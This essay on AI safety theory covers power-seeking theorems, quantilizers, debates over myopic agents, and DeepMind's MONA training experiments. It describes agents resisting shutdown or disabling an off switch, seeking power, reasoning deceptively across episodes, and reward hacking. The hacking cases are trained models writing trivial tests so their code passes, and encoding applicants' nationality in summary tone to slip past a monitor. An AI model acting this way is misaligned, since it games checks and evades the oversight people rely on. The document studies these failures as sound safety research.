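| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 62.5% | 72.5% | 75% |
| 10 | 50% | 70.5% | 86.8% | 90.9% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 75.0% | 94.9% | 99.9% |

An agent with γ = 0.5 that examines all 1,000 states is about as likely to prefer the hub as an agent with γ near 1 that examines three. So this example gives no general reason to think a short horizon is safer than light search, or the reverse, unless the horizon or the amount of search is at its minimum.

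Light search also stops protecting against this if the agent has a good value function. Suppose it has learned that the best of three final states gives an average reward of 0.75. With γ near 1, it goes to the hub whenever the reward for stopping is below 0.75, which happens 75% of the time. It makes this choice without examining any of the final states.

Limited knowledge can change which states count as powerful. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe an agent with 10^(10^10) possible actions. Half of them lead left, where the agent can easily reach either of two final states. The other half lead right, where one action leads to a third final state, another to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. A perfect optimizer has more options on the right. But an agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly never find the actions that lead to the third and fourth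 states, so it is better off going left.

Turner and colleagues define a second version of POWER to capture this, based on the best policy the agent knows. Suppose rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the agent is far-sighted. Its POWER at the start is 1/2 when it knows nothing and acts randomly, 3/4 when it can reach the three easy final states, and 5/6 when it can reach all five. By this measure, an agent gains power by learning to search better, even if nothing in its environment changes.

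### Why weak optimization is not enough

Turner and Tadepalli show that settling for good enough doesn't guarantee that an agent will leave power alone. Their proof doesn't depend on how well the agent optimizes. It requires the decision procedure to be retargetable, meaning that a change to its settings, such as its reward function, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose that each setting that makes the agent favour set A can be turned into n different settings that make it favour set B, with no overlaps. Then at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A.

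The main illustration of the power-seeking theorems is a simplified Pac-Man with three outcomes. The player can die now, or survive and end the game with a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. Death is the best outcome in two of the six, so an agent that maximizes utility survives in the other four.

The same count works for much weaker choosers. A satisficer picks at random among all outcomes above a utility threshold, here 3. A Boltzmann chooser picks each outcome with probability proportional to e^(utility/T), where T is a temperature, so it usually picks good outcomes but sometimes bad ones. The table shows each agent's chance of survival, with T = 1.

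| Agent | Death has utility 0 | Death has utility 5 | Death has utility 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 100% | 100% | 0% | 67% |
| Boltzmann chooser | almost 100% | 99.3% | 0.7% | 67% |
| Satisficer | 100% | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| Random chooser | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Minimizer | 0% | 100% | 100% | 67% |

The average is the same for every agent because each of the three outcomes is equally likely across the six assignments. Weaker optimization makes the agent less responsive to its goal but no less likely to survive on average. Turner and Tadepalli prove that the tendency also holds for best-of-n agents that draw their candidates uniformly from the available outcomes.

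This seems to conflict with the hub example, where an agent that examined only one option had no preference for the hub, but the two cases draw their candidates from different sources. Turner and Tadepalli's random agent picks a final outcome and then steers towards it, which they liken to "driving to a randomly chosen destination" rather than turning the steering wheel at random. With three final states beyond the hub, an agent that picks a random destination passes through the hub 75% of the time, while one that picks a random first action does so 50% of the time. If the base policy proposes each destination equally often, the agent favours the hub without any search. A language model's base policy probably fits neither description, since it reflects training data rather than a uniform draw over actions or outcomes.

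The counting argument also applies to myopic agents, but it can imply that most of them would fail to preserve themselves. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts with five possible actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. An agent that maximizes immediate reward will choose another action under at least four times as many reward assignments as it will choose "down". Turner and Tadepalli then imagine that every action except "down" is fatal. For agents that care about later outcomes, most reward functions now favour "down", because staying alive keeps more outcomes available, but most myopic agents would still choose another action and die.

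Changing an agent's reward can redirect it towards distant outcomes only if it can learn to reach them. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never learned to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so no choice of reward could make it prefer the outcomes outside. An algorithm that explores three more rooms can be redirected by swapping the rewards for a key in the first room and a sword outside it, because it goes for whichever is worth more. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be easier to redirect in this way. Search during training can therefore give an agent the ability to seek power even if a developer limits its search in deployment.

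### Quantilizers

Quantilizers, proposed by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), are a form of weak optimization that comes with a guarantee. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the motivation with an agent told to make money on the stock market. The agent might accidentally cause a crash because its goal doesn't mention crashes.

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the actions a person might take. It ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and draws at random from what remains. An action in the top fraction that had a base chance of p now has a chance of p/q, so no outcome becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If q = 0.01, for example, a harmful outcome with a base chance of 0.001 can become at most 0.1 likely.

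Best-of-n has a similar limit, since n draws can multiply the chance of a particular plan by at most n. In the trailer model, 100 draws included the plan about 9.5% of the time, close to the quantilizer's 10%. So capping the number of candidates gives much of the same protection as a quantilizer, provided harmful plans are rare in the base policy and the cap covers the whole task.

Applying the quantilizer at each step can make its guarantee useless. A quantilizer that ranks whole plans with q = 0.01 collects the trailer at most 10% of the time. If it ranks actions separately at each of the three steps, each action's probability can rise a hundredfold, enough to take it from 0.1 to 1. If a far-sighted value function ranked the actions, the quantilizer would collect the trailer every time.

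The guarantee also depends on the quality of the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, then asks where a trusted distribution would come from. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem covers quantilizers whose base distribution is uniform over outcomes, which still favour the larger set. This is consistent with Taylor's bound because a uniform distribution over Pac-Man's outcomes already gives survival a 2/3 chance, so a cap of 1/q times that chance doesn't restrict it.

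*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that satisficers and quantilizers would lose too much performance to be worthwhile, because they restrict all of an agent's planning and execution. It takes a more favourable view of myopic training, which avoids optimizing over long periods without hindering performance over short ones. This comparison is about performance and doesn't show that the short-horizon agent would be safer.

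### How a short horizon can make an agent reckless

A short horizon can create a different danger when an agent might run out of resources. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose budgets rise and fall with their rewards. An agent has to stop when its budget reaches zero, so it can't lose more than it has left, much like a company with limited liability.

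Their example is an assistant whose budget is the user's remaining goodwill. A satisfied user adds 10 points and a neutral one adds 1. A dissatisfied user costs 20 points and a very dissatisfied one costs 100. The assistant has three options:

| Response | Possible results | Expected reward | Expected reward with 10 points left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | Always neutral | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% satisfied, 10% dissatisfied | 7 | 8 |
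| Extreme answer | 95% satisfied, 5% very dissatisfied | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer has the highest expected reward, and an agent with a large enough budget chooses it. But an agent with 10 points and one round left can lose at most 10 points from either kind of dissatisfaction. The extreme answer then looks best, although it exposes the user to the worst outcome.

A longer horizon discourages the extreme answer because the agent has more future reward to lose. Suppose that continuing the conversation is worth V points, whatever the remaining budget. With 10 points left, asking for more detail is worth more than the extreme answer when 1 + V > 9 + 0.95V, or V > 160, which is about 23 further rounds at 7 points each. In the policies that Jarne Ornia and colleagues computed, the agent stops choosing the risky action once the horizon reaches somewhere between 100 and 200 steps.

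Larger penalties don't solve the problem. If the designer raises the penalty for a very dissatisfied user from 100 points to 1,000, an agent with 10 points left still loses only 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues suggest rewarding a safe alternative instead, but this can rule out the bad outcome only if some available action never leads to it.

The long-horizon agent is careful in order to keep operating, and the agents in Turner and colleagues' theorem avoid shutdown for the same reason. Shortening the horizon weakens both the agent's reason to preserve itself and its reason to avoid disasters that would end its run. How serious this is depends on whether the agent suffers the consequences of its mistakes before its horizon ends. Jarne Ornia and colleagues assume a single resource and a perfectly rational agent that knows all the probabilities, so the exact crossover points would not apply to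 a deployed system.

### From reward functions to trained systems

These theorems compare what different reward functions would favour. Predicting what a trained system will do also requires knowing which goals training is likely to produce and whether the system pursues them consistently.

Thorstad's most serious objection concerns the first of these. Even if an agent would avoid shutdown under most rearrangements of its values, it doesn't follow that it could easily have had those values. Thorstad gives the example of someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers produces a robber, but we wouldn't conclude that this person nearly became one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options would greatly increase the number of criminal rearrangements without making the person any more likely to commit a crime. In the earlier paper,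 Thorstad adds that a theorem with no assumptions about an agent's designers shows at most that designers should use some judgement.

Turner and colleagues partly concede the point, noting that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice and that developers usually try to specify a good reward function. They also say that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) went further and predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world, but this prediction needs assumptions beyond those in the theorem.

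One missing assumption is about how much power the agent would seek. Thorstad points out that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. Greater POWER only puts an agent in a better position to achieve its goals, whatever they are, so even an agent that wants to save the whales could seek it. Tarsney notes that one agent's gain in power need not be another's loss, though it often will be when they want different things and neither will give way.

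Turner and Tadepalli give a reason to expect the theorems to matter anyway. Developers want training methods that can produce agents for many different tasks, and such methods are retargetable almost by definition. But they are retargetable across the tasks that developers choose, which may be a much narrower set than all possible rearrangements of rewards. If nearly all useful long-term tasks benefit from more resources, the narrower set could still show a strong tendency toward acquiring them. Finding out whether these tasks do benefit would require studying the tasks themselves, because counting rearrangements can't establish it.

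A trained agent's goals can also differ from the reward function it was trained on. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that they use "reward function" loosely when they let it stand for an agent's goals. During training, rewards adjust the network's parameters, but this doesn't guarantee that the network will try to maximize reward in new situations. Similarly, the tie in the hub example holds for an agent that plans with γ = 0, but not for every agent trained with γ = 0. A theorem about trained agents has to start from the training method, as Farquhar and colleagues do in their result on control incentives under myopic training.

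## The dispute over powerful but short-sighted planners

Companies want AI that can run a research programme or grow a business. An agent whose planning horizon has been shortened for safety, so that it cares only about its next step, seems useless for either. Some AI safety researchers think such an agent could still contribute to long-term work, and search as hard as its developer liked, if someone else judged each step. Others think that any system capable of long-term work carries the dangers of a long horizon, no matter which part of it does the long-term planning.

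### Carlsmith's conditions for power-seeking

In the essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists conditions an AI must meet before it would seek power as a means to some further goal. Some concern agency. The AI must be capable of agentic planning (searching over plans, choosing between them and carrying them out), and this planning must drive its behaviour. It must stick to its plan long enough to finish it. Its search must also include at least one plan for gaining power in ways its designers didn't intend.

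Other conditions concern motivation. The AI must care at least a little about outcomes in the world, and it must have an "adequate time horizon", long enough to get power and use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task might not have time to hack into extra computers, even if they would help.

For an AI to try to seize power, its best plan for doing so must also look better to it than its best alternative. Carlsmith compares the AI to an employee who has an even chance of getting away with stealing $10 million from an employer. The employee has to weigh the money against a satisfactory job, a dislike of lying, life on the run and the risk of prison. So a far-sighted AI that searches well might still choose not to seize power.

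Planning horizon and search effort affect different conditions on this list. Search effort affects whether the AI considers a plan for gaining power, and planning horizon affects whether that plan would be useful to it. Since all the conditions have to hold, removing either of these two conditions should be enough to prevent this kind of power-seeking.

But the two are connected, because the horizon an AI needs depends on how quickly it can get and use power. In the trailer model, a search that found a one-step route to the trailer would cut the horizon needed from 5 steps to 2. A horizon limit that is safe for a weak searcher can therefore fail for a stronger one.

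### A billion dollars by the end of next year

Carlsmith gives an example of a useful short-sighted agent in an earlier report, *Scheming AIs*. Someone wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. An AI suggests a plan, then further steps as circumstances change. It cares only about the reward for its latest suggestion, and it isn't powerful enough to seize control of that reward. If the person can recognize good steps but can't devise them, the AI's best way to earn its reward is to suggest steps that actually lead to the billion dollars.

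The AI may have to think about December to make a good suggestion in March. Carlsmith accepts that the AI is, in a sense, optimizing for a long-term goal, but it does so only in ways that earn reward in March. It has no reason of its own to gain influence by December.

The example depends on good steps being easier to recognize than to devise. More search makes this assumption less reliable, because an AI that compares more candidates is more likely to find one that the reviewer wrongly prefers. Suppose that one candidate in 10,000 is a harmful step that the reviewer would rate above every good one, and that the AI makes one suggestion a week. If it compares 10 candidates each time, the chance that it suggests at least one such step in a year is about 5%. With the same planning horizon, the chance rises to 41% for 100 candidates and to over 99% for 1,000.

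Carlsmith notes that this kind of failure produces plans that look good but don't work, rather than plans designed to help the AI take over. The difference matters for the AI's incentives, but a bad plan could still do a lot of damage. Researchers could measure the problem on projects whose results are known. If reviewers' ratings predict those results less accurately as the AI searches harder, a short horizon won't make the arrangement reliable.

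Many useful tasks don't need a year-long plan at all. Carlsmith expects that short-sighted AI could do much of the work of AI safety research, such as finding bugs, running short experiments and drafting papers. But Carlsmith also grants four reasons for pessimism:

- The most important long-term tasks may be too hard for people even to check.
- Developers may not control an AI's goals well enough to make it care only about the short term.
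- Someone could fairly easily turn a powerful short-sighted AI into a dangerous long-term optimizer.
- Short-sighted AI may not be able to compete with AI trained directly on long-term goals.

The second is a problem even when training uses short conversations. A company that trains a model to refuse to help build a bomb wants it to refuse even if the bomb won't go off for ten years. The model may learn to care about distant harm, as the company wants, but concern for the distant future is also one of Carlsmith's conditions for power-seeking.

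### Hubinger's myopic agent

Evan Hubinger went further than Carlsmith in *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (evhub, 2021). Hubinger proposed looking for a simple type of agent that could do everything people want from a powerful AI and would never have a reason to deceive them. Hubinger thought the best candidate was an agent that cares only about its next action.

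Hubinger's agent would score an action by a property of the action itself, such as how closely it matches what a trusted adviser would do, whereas an ordinary planner scores an action by its consequences. Hubinger's example is HCH, an imaginary process in which a person answers questions with the help of copies of that person, who can consult further copies. If HCH would respond to a question with a ten-year plan, the agent tries to produce the same plan. It may search hard and reason about all ten years, but only to work out what HCH would say.

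In the delivery van example, the software might score 1 for choosing the same action as an expert dispatcher and 0 for any other action. A dispatcher planning 20 steps ahead would collect the trailer, so the software would collect it too, even though it puts no value on the 31 extra parcels the trailer makes possible. It would disable its off switch only if the dispatcher would. If it imitates the dispatcher correctly, its behaviour is therefore as safe as the dispatcher's.

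Hubinger also cites a proof by Alex Turner, whose power-seeking theorems concern rewards attached to states of the world. Turner showed that the general tendency to seek power disappears when the objective instead concerns the agent's sequence of actions and observations. Like those theorems, this result covers the range of possible objectives, so a developer would still have to produce an agent with a harmless one.

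### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, replied in the comments on Hubinger's post that calling the agent myopic misses the source of the danger. He gave the example of an AI that designs a nanosystem, a machine with molecule-sized parts, whose effects unfold over hours and days. He argued that an AI can produce such a design only by doing far-sighted work. In his view, the short-sightedness of some part of the AI is as irrelevant as the fact that its transistors contain no model of the future.

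Another commenter restated this as a conservation law, under which an AI whose plans succeed in bringing about specific distant consequences must have reasoned about distant consequences. Yudkowsky endorsed this version, and Turner offered a reason to believe it. Someone who has to reach a shop without knowing which of two roads will be closed needs a plan that responds to the closure. An ambitious plan has to cope with many more obstacles, possibly including the designers' attempts to shut the AI down.

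Hubinger agreed with Turner but said this was separate from myopia. So both sides accept that a useful agent has to reason about the distant future. They disagree about whether that reasoning can reliably serve a goal that ends with the next action.

A commenter called dxu, arguing on Yudkowsky's behalf, said that an imitation of a far-sighted process would either be too poor to do the useful work or good enough to copy any deception too. Hubinger proposed imitating a process that wouldn't deceive anyone, such as HCH, which would be far too slow to run directly.

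Edouard Harris, another commenter, compared the imitation proposal to copying a trustworthy person called Bob and running the copy a million times faster. Yudkowsky replied that accurate copies would arrive many years too late, and that imperfect ones would become deadly if people used them for vast amounts of work. Hubinger accepted this as an objection to training an AI on Bob's behaviour and hoping for the best, but the proposal was for an agent that actually aimed to imitate Bob, along with methods for checking that developers had built one.

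Yudkowsky sometimes attributed the danger to strong search, as in a 2021 conversation with Ngo, where he located it in "the search being strong and effective at all". But "search" here means any process that reliably finds actions leading to a chosen result, including biological evolution, and not just comparing many options. He also didn't rule out that a system could safely prove a theorem somewhat beyond human reach by combining a huge memory with deep search. His worry was about search for ways to change the world, which involves distant consequences as well as effort.

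### Testing both views on the billion-dollar example

On both views, a good adviser in Carlsmith's example will recommend acquiring resources. A person who wants to make a billion dollars needs capital, staff and customers. An adviser with a horizon of one suggestion will recommend getting them if its reviewer rewards steps that work. Yudkowsky is right that this follows from the task, whatever the adviser cares about. Shortening the adviser's horizon doesn't reduce the resources the plan requires.

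The difference concerns the adviser's own power. Suppose that in June the adviser could recommend that the company give it sole control of the bank accounts, which would make its later advice easier to carry out. A far-sighted adviser has a reason to push for this and to hide the risks. Hubinger's adviser recommends it only if that earns the best score in June. If the reviewer dislikes the idea, the adviser has no reason to look for a subtler way to get the same control. It also gains nothing by stopping the company from replacing it in July.

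So Hubinger's distinction is coherent, because the conservation law implies that something has to reason about December without implying that it has to care what happens then. Yudkowsky partly accepted this when discussing a planner that solves only hypothetical problems, which he said would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". But he expected its design to be very close to that of a dangerous planner, much as an AI that can drive red cars is close to one that can drive blue cars.

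The post *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* adds that hard problems need powerful plans, and that it is hard to specify a search that finds powerful plans but excludes deadly ones. Training an AI to produce only plans that seem reasonable may not help, because some of them could be deceptive. Deceptive plans are also a problem for a short-sighted adviser, because its safety depends on whether the reviewer can recognize dangerous plans.

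Researchers could test whether a trained adviser is short-sighted by having it choose between two suggestions that reviewers rate equally, only one of which would improve its own position later. An adviser that optimises only its current score should show no consistent preference. If the adviser favours the advantageous suggestion only when it predicts further rounds, later rewards are affecting its choice.

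### How a myopic agent can still act for the future

*Open Problems with Myopia* explains how even a myopic agent, which cares only about its present reward, could have unusual reasons to give some of it up. In its example, an agent can press a button to gain 1 point in the current episode (a single run of the task), but it then loses 10 points in the next one. A myopic agent should press the button. An agent that doesn't is giving up reward now for more reward later, as an agent also does when it behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals afterwards.

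The agent might notice that the agent in the previous episode reasoned exactly as it does. If it presses the button, its predecessor probably did too, so it ends up with 1 − 10 = −9 points. If it doesn't, its predecessor probably didn't either, so it gets 0. It therefore has a reason not to press the button even though it cares only about the current episode. This way of deciding is called superrationality.

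Uncertainty about time can have a similar effect. Suppose pressing the button takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000, and the agent doesn't know which step it is on. If it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past step 1,000, the expected penalty outweighs the 1 point it would gain. Similarly, an agent that can't tell training from deployment might behave deceptively in both.

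In another case, the agent can press a button that ends the run and earns it 1 point, or lose 1 point so that its predecessor gains 10. The agent may suspect that it is a simulation its predecessor is running to decide whether the agent should exist. It then has a reason to accept the loss. This case is a version of a puzzle called counterfactual mugging.

These failures require the agent to reason about other versions of itself, which a simple agent wouldn't do. A short horizon may therefore become less reliable as an agent gets better at reasoning. *Open Problems with Myopia* suggests looking for a deliberately "dumb" decision theory that ignores such reasoning. Hubinger pointed to a proposal called LCDT, under which an agent assumes that its actions can't influence other agents. Joe Collman, commenting on Hubinger's post, agreed that LCDT removes the unwanted incentives but expected it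 to be too broken to do anything useful.

Ordinary training may not produce superrational agents. A comment on *Open Problems with Myopia* argues that current reinforcement learning methods push reward-seeking agents to take the immediate gain, because they reinforce individual actions. Selecting between whole policies could instead favour agents that cooperate across episodes. Developers could test this by training agents with each method and seeing which ones press the button.

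A more basic problem is that a myopic agent can have any goal. One that wants only to avoid pressing the button will leave it alone, even if it doesn't care about the future. For any sequence of actions, however harmful, some myopic goal would favour it. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes the extreme versions as unlikely in practice. Still, knowing an agent's horizon isn't enough to know that it is safe.

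### Ngo's objections to myopic training

In *Arguments against myopic training* (2020), Richard Ngo, the AI researcher from the conversation with Yudkowsky, questioned whether training an AI on immediate feedback brings any benefit. The drawback is that the reviewer has to predict later results and include them in the feedback, because the AI isn't rewarded for them when they happen. In the billion-dollar example, an agent trained on the final outcome could learn from the bank balance in December, while a myopic one needs a reviewer who can judge each step months earlier.

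Ngo also argued that someone who could give perfect approval for every action could turn that approval into a perfect reward for a far-sighted agent, at least when there are few possible actions. If so, any advantage of myopic training must come from how it handles imperfect feedback.

Defenders of myopic training reply that it helps in this very case. Suppose an agent earns a reward for each berry it collects. It may learn to gain power because power brings more berries. A reviewer who scores the agent's actions directly can disapprove when it starts to seek power. A small mistake in the reviewer's approval seems less likely to lead to disaster than a small mistake in a reward that the agent maximizes over a long period.

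This reply assumes that the reviewer understands the action and can judge it independently. *Open Problems with Myopia* adapts an example from Ngo in which an agent plans to write a novel full of pro-AI propaganda. Reading the novel may persuade the reviewer to approve it, but a reviewer who doesn't read it is less able to predict its effects. A cautious reviewer could reject everything that is hard to judge, but the agent would then be much less useful.

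Ngo's other objection is that myopic training doesn't necessarily produce myopic reasoning. In the comments on Hubinger's post, Ngo asked why an AI trained to imitate HCH wouldn't acquire HCH's long-term goals, since it has to make long-term plans anyway. Hubinger agreed that training on imitation alone probably wouldn't produce the intended agent, which is why the proposal included further steps. Ngo still saw no reason why myopia would be easier to instil than obedience. The disagreement is about what training produces, so experiments that vary the training horizon bear on it more directly than further argument.

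### How short calls become a far-sighted system

Someone could still use a short-sighted model as part of a far-sighted system. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* tells a story about a language model that has no memory between answers and can't plan anything that would take a person more than about ten seconds of thought. A user asks it for a better way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow. The model responds with a short script that asks it for a list of ideas, asks it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code.

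In the story, one of these calls to the model detects that the calls are badly coordinated and writes a program to help later ones. Another program saves its results in a database. The calls that share the database coordinate much better than the rest and shut the others down. The model hasn't changed, but the programs around it now work together toward the goal.

The story is fiction, and a commenter on the post criticized it for presenting an intuition as an argument. But the basic mechanism is real. *hubcap.php* (Willison, 2023) describes a 24-line script by Dave Hulbert that takes a goal and repeatedly prompts a language model for the next command. The script waits three seconds before running each command so the user can cancel anything dangerous.

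The van example shows what each part of such a system contributes. Suppose the software calls a model for one action at a time, and the model optimizes only the score for its current answer. A loop lets the van keep acting, but if each call starts afresh, the model may abandon the trailer halfway. A memory records for the next call that the van has completed two of the three steps, and a goal file supplies the reason to take the third. If the goal is as many parcels as possible in 20 steps, and the model's score depends on how well each answer serves that goal, the highest-scoring first action is to start collecting the trailer. The whole system then has a planning horizon of 20 steps, although each call optimizes only the score for its own answer.

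The same system could resist shutdown. If disabling the off switch would lead to more deliveries before the deadline, a call that recommends disabling it could score well, unless the file or the scoring rule forbids that. The call itself gains nothing from staying on, so the incentive comes from the goal that connects the calls.

Limiting how much text a model can read at once would weaken this effect but might not prevent it. In the conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky listed such limits among the obvious ways to reduce danger, but warned that information about earlier events could leak through whatever the model still reads. A saved file is designed to carry such information. Yudkowsky also recalled that Transformer-XL, a model trained to use about 380 tokens of text, later worked with about 4,000.

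Chaining supports Carlsmith's concession that a short-sighted AI can easily become a dangerous long-term optimizer. Yudkowsky made the same point when he described a planner as "only one line of outer shell command away" from a dangerous agent. Carlsmith replies that the wrong command could make many powerful things dangerous, including an AI with good goals, and that this doesn't make them all equally dangerous to begin with. His reply is strongest if the developer controls the loop, the memory and the goal file, and much weaker if the model can write and start new programs, since the system could then extend its own horizon.

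If chained short calls can handle long projects, a developer may not need to train a model on long-term goals to keep up with rivals. But this also gives companies a strong commercial incentive to build the chains. Researchers could test how much of the danger comes from the connections between calls by running one model on the same task and removing the memory and the goal file in turn, while keeping total search fixed.

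### How much advantage long-range planning brings

The argument so far assumes that foresight would make an AI much more powerful. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing …*, Barak and Edelman argue that long-range planning brings less advantage than people fear, partly because the future is very hard to predict. They present their claims as more likely true than false, not as proven.

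The trailer model can show how unpredictable the world must be to make a long-range plan worthless. Suppose that after every step, an unforeseen event may make the trailer useless and return the van to delivering one parcel per step. For an agent with a very long horizon, the original trailer is still worth collecting unless the chance of this is above about 26% per step. If the trailer takes 30 steps to collect, the limit falls to about 2.8%. Unpredictability makes slow schemes much less attractive, but it gives less protection against quick ones.

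An agent can also respond to events it failed to predict. Turner's driver doesn't need to know in advance which road will be closed, as long as the driver can change route. Money and computing power are useful in many futures, so an agent that can't predict which one will happen may have more reason to gather them.

An agent that can't predict events has an incentive to control them, so it may also try to make its surroundings more predictable. Yudkowsky told Ngo that even a superintelligent AI couldn't pick the winning ticket in a truly random lottery unless it rigged the lottery.

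So even if Barak and Edelman are right about elaborate schemes, a long horizon could still make an agent seek general-purpose power. Their argument is more encouraging for developers, who would lose little by limiting foresight if it adds little to performance. Researchers could test this by giving long-horizon and short-horizon agents the same amount of search, then comparing them in environments that are increasingly hard to predict.

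### What a rule on long-term planning agents would have to cover

Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell proposed in *Science* in 2024 that governments regulate long-term planning agents. Regulators would have to decide whether to cover every system with a long planning horizon or only those that also search well.

To target deliberate power-seeking, the definition must require both a long horizon and enough ability to find plans that make use of it. A rule based only on horizon would also cover simple delivery software that plans for the next hundred stops but poses little danger, while one based only on search effort would cover the short-sighted van, which searches hard but has no reason to gather resources for later.

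The number of options a system examines before each action would be a poor measure of that ability, because a trained policy can carry out long plans with almost no search. Regulators would do better to measure what the system can achieve, or to count the computation used in both training and operation.

The rule would also have to apply to the whole system. If it applied only to individual models, a company could run a short-sighted model in a loop with a goal file, and the resulting system would escape regulation. A rule limited to long-term planners would not cover single-step reward hacking, which regulators would have to address separately.

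Planning horizon may be harder to verify than search effort. A developer who trains an agent by reinforcement learning can report its discount factor and the length of its training episodes. A language model has no equivalent setting for how much weight it gives distant outcomes, and even short conversations may teach it to consider them. Until tests can reliably measure a model's horizon, regulators would have to use what they can inspect, such as the goals a company gives its system, how long the system runs without review and what it can store between calls.

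## Training experiments that vary the horizon

Ngo questioned whether training an AI on immediate feedback brings any benefit. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025. They trained pairs of agents on the same tasks with the same rewards, changing only which actions a reward reinforced. In ordinary training, a reward at the end of a task reinforces the earlier actions that led to it, while in their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a reward reinforces only the action that earned it. Ordinary training led to multi-step reward hacking in three settings, and MONA did not.

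Although none of these agents gathered money or computing power, each hack began with a preparatory step that brought no extra reward at the time but led to more reward later, much like collecting the trailer. The experiments therefore test whether a shorter horizon removes the incentive to take such steps.

### What each agent maximizes

In a situation s, an ordinary agent picks the action a that maximizes

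r(s, a) + V(s′)

where s′ is the situation that follows and V is the value function. A myopic agent maximizes r(s, a) alone. Such an agent would fail at any task whose payoff comes late, so MONA puts some foresight back into the reward:

r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The estimate can come from a person, a hand-written rule or another model, but it must be made without observing the action's results.

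Both V and the approval stand in for future outcomes, but training fits V to what actually happened, including outcomes that the reward wrongly scores as good. If disabling the depot camera lets the van log parcels it never delivered, V rises as soon as the camera is off, but the approval rises only if the overseer thinks disabling it is a good idea.

A MONA agent's performance depends on the approval it receives. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the true future value under an optimal policy, the one-step agent is optimal over the whole task. If it equals the future value under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. In the first result, "optimal" means optimal for the reward as the designer wrote it, so an overseer who based approval on the best policy for a flawed reward would teach a MONA agent to exploit the flaw.

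There is also a version with an adjustable horizon of M steps, which maximizes

r₁ + γr₂ + … (M terms) + approval

This agent counts real rewards for M steps, with a cut-off rather than a gradual discount, and relies on approval for everything later. Setting M to 1 gives MONA, and setting it to the length of the task gives ordinary training.

### Which parts of the future the agent has reason to control

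The theorem behind MONA uses a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it influences. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts for the action. In ordinary training, paths run from the action through every later situation to every later reward, so the agent has an incentive to control them all. In MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval count, so by the theorem the agent has an incentive to control only those two and the situation its action produces.

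A MONA agent therefore has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action, but not to use that action to make the overseer easier to mislead later.

The guarantee is exact only for M = 1. With a longer cut-off, rewards beyond the horizon still shape how the agent will act at later steps, and those later actions affect which action is best now. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be less dangerous than ordinary training but hard to predict.

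They also show that an agent can find a long hack by accident if the preparation happens to pay off within M steps. A longer horizon does not always bring more reward. In one three-step example, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points, the maximum possible, while an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

### Writing tests and then passing them

In the test-writing experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored each test for validity and correctness, but not for whether the tests covered the whole problem. The reward for the code was the fraction of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The model could already program well, so it was prompted to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training.

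After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to write tests that were easy to pass. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, with an already sorted list, and then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents earned more of the measured reward than the MONA agents but did worse on high-quality tests that the agents never saw.

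Both kinds of agent tried the hack during training, but training reinforced it in only one kind. This fits the trailer model, in which a short-sighted agent that searched hard often found the plan but always rejected it.

### Hiding an applicant's nationality

In the second experiment, the same model decided on loan applications. It first summarized an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant after reading only the summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time, because all the applicants to accept were Welsh and all those to reject were English. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point. An agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points, while one that encoded nationality in the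 summary could average 1.

The ordinary agents scored above the 0.4 limit by varying the tone of their summaries, which almost never triggered a monitor that penalized any hint of nationality. Their summary for a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 mentioned "a very low debt-to-income ratio", while the one for an English teacher with the same figures mentioned "very little disposable income". When the researchers swapped the nationality on an application and changed nothing else, the ordinary agents' performance fell sharply. The MONA agents' performance did not change and was close to the 0.4 limit.

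In one run, the team accidentally reversed the monitor's sign and rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, but the agent still hid the nationality in the tone of the summary. This suggests that the monitor didn't teach the agent to hide what it was doing. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began, so it learned the hidden method first.

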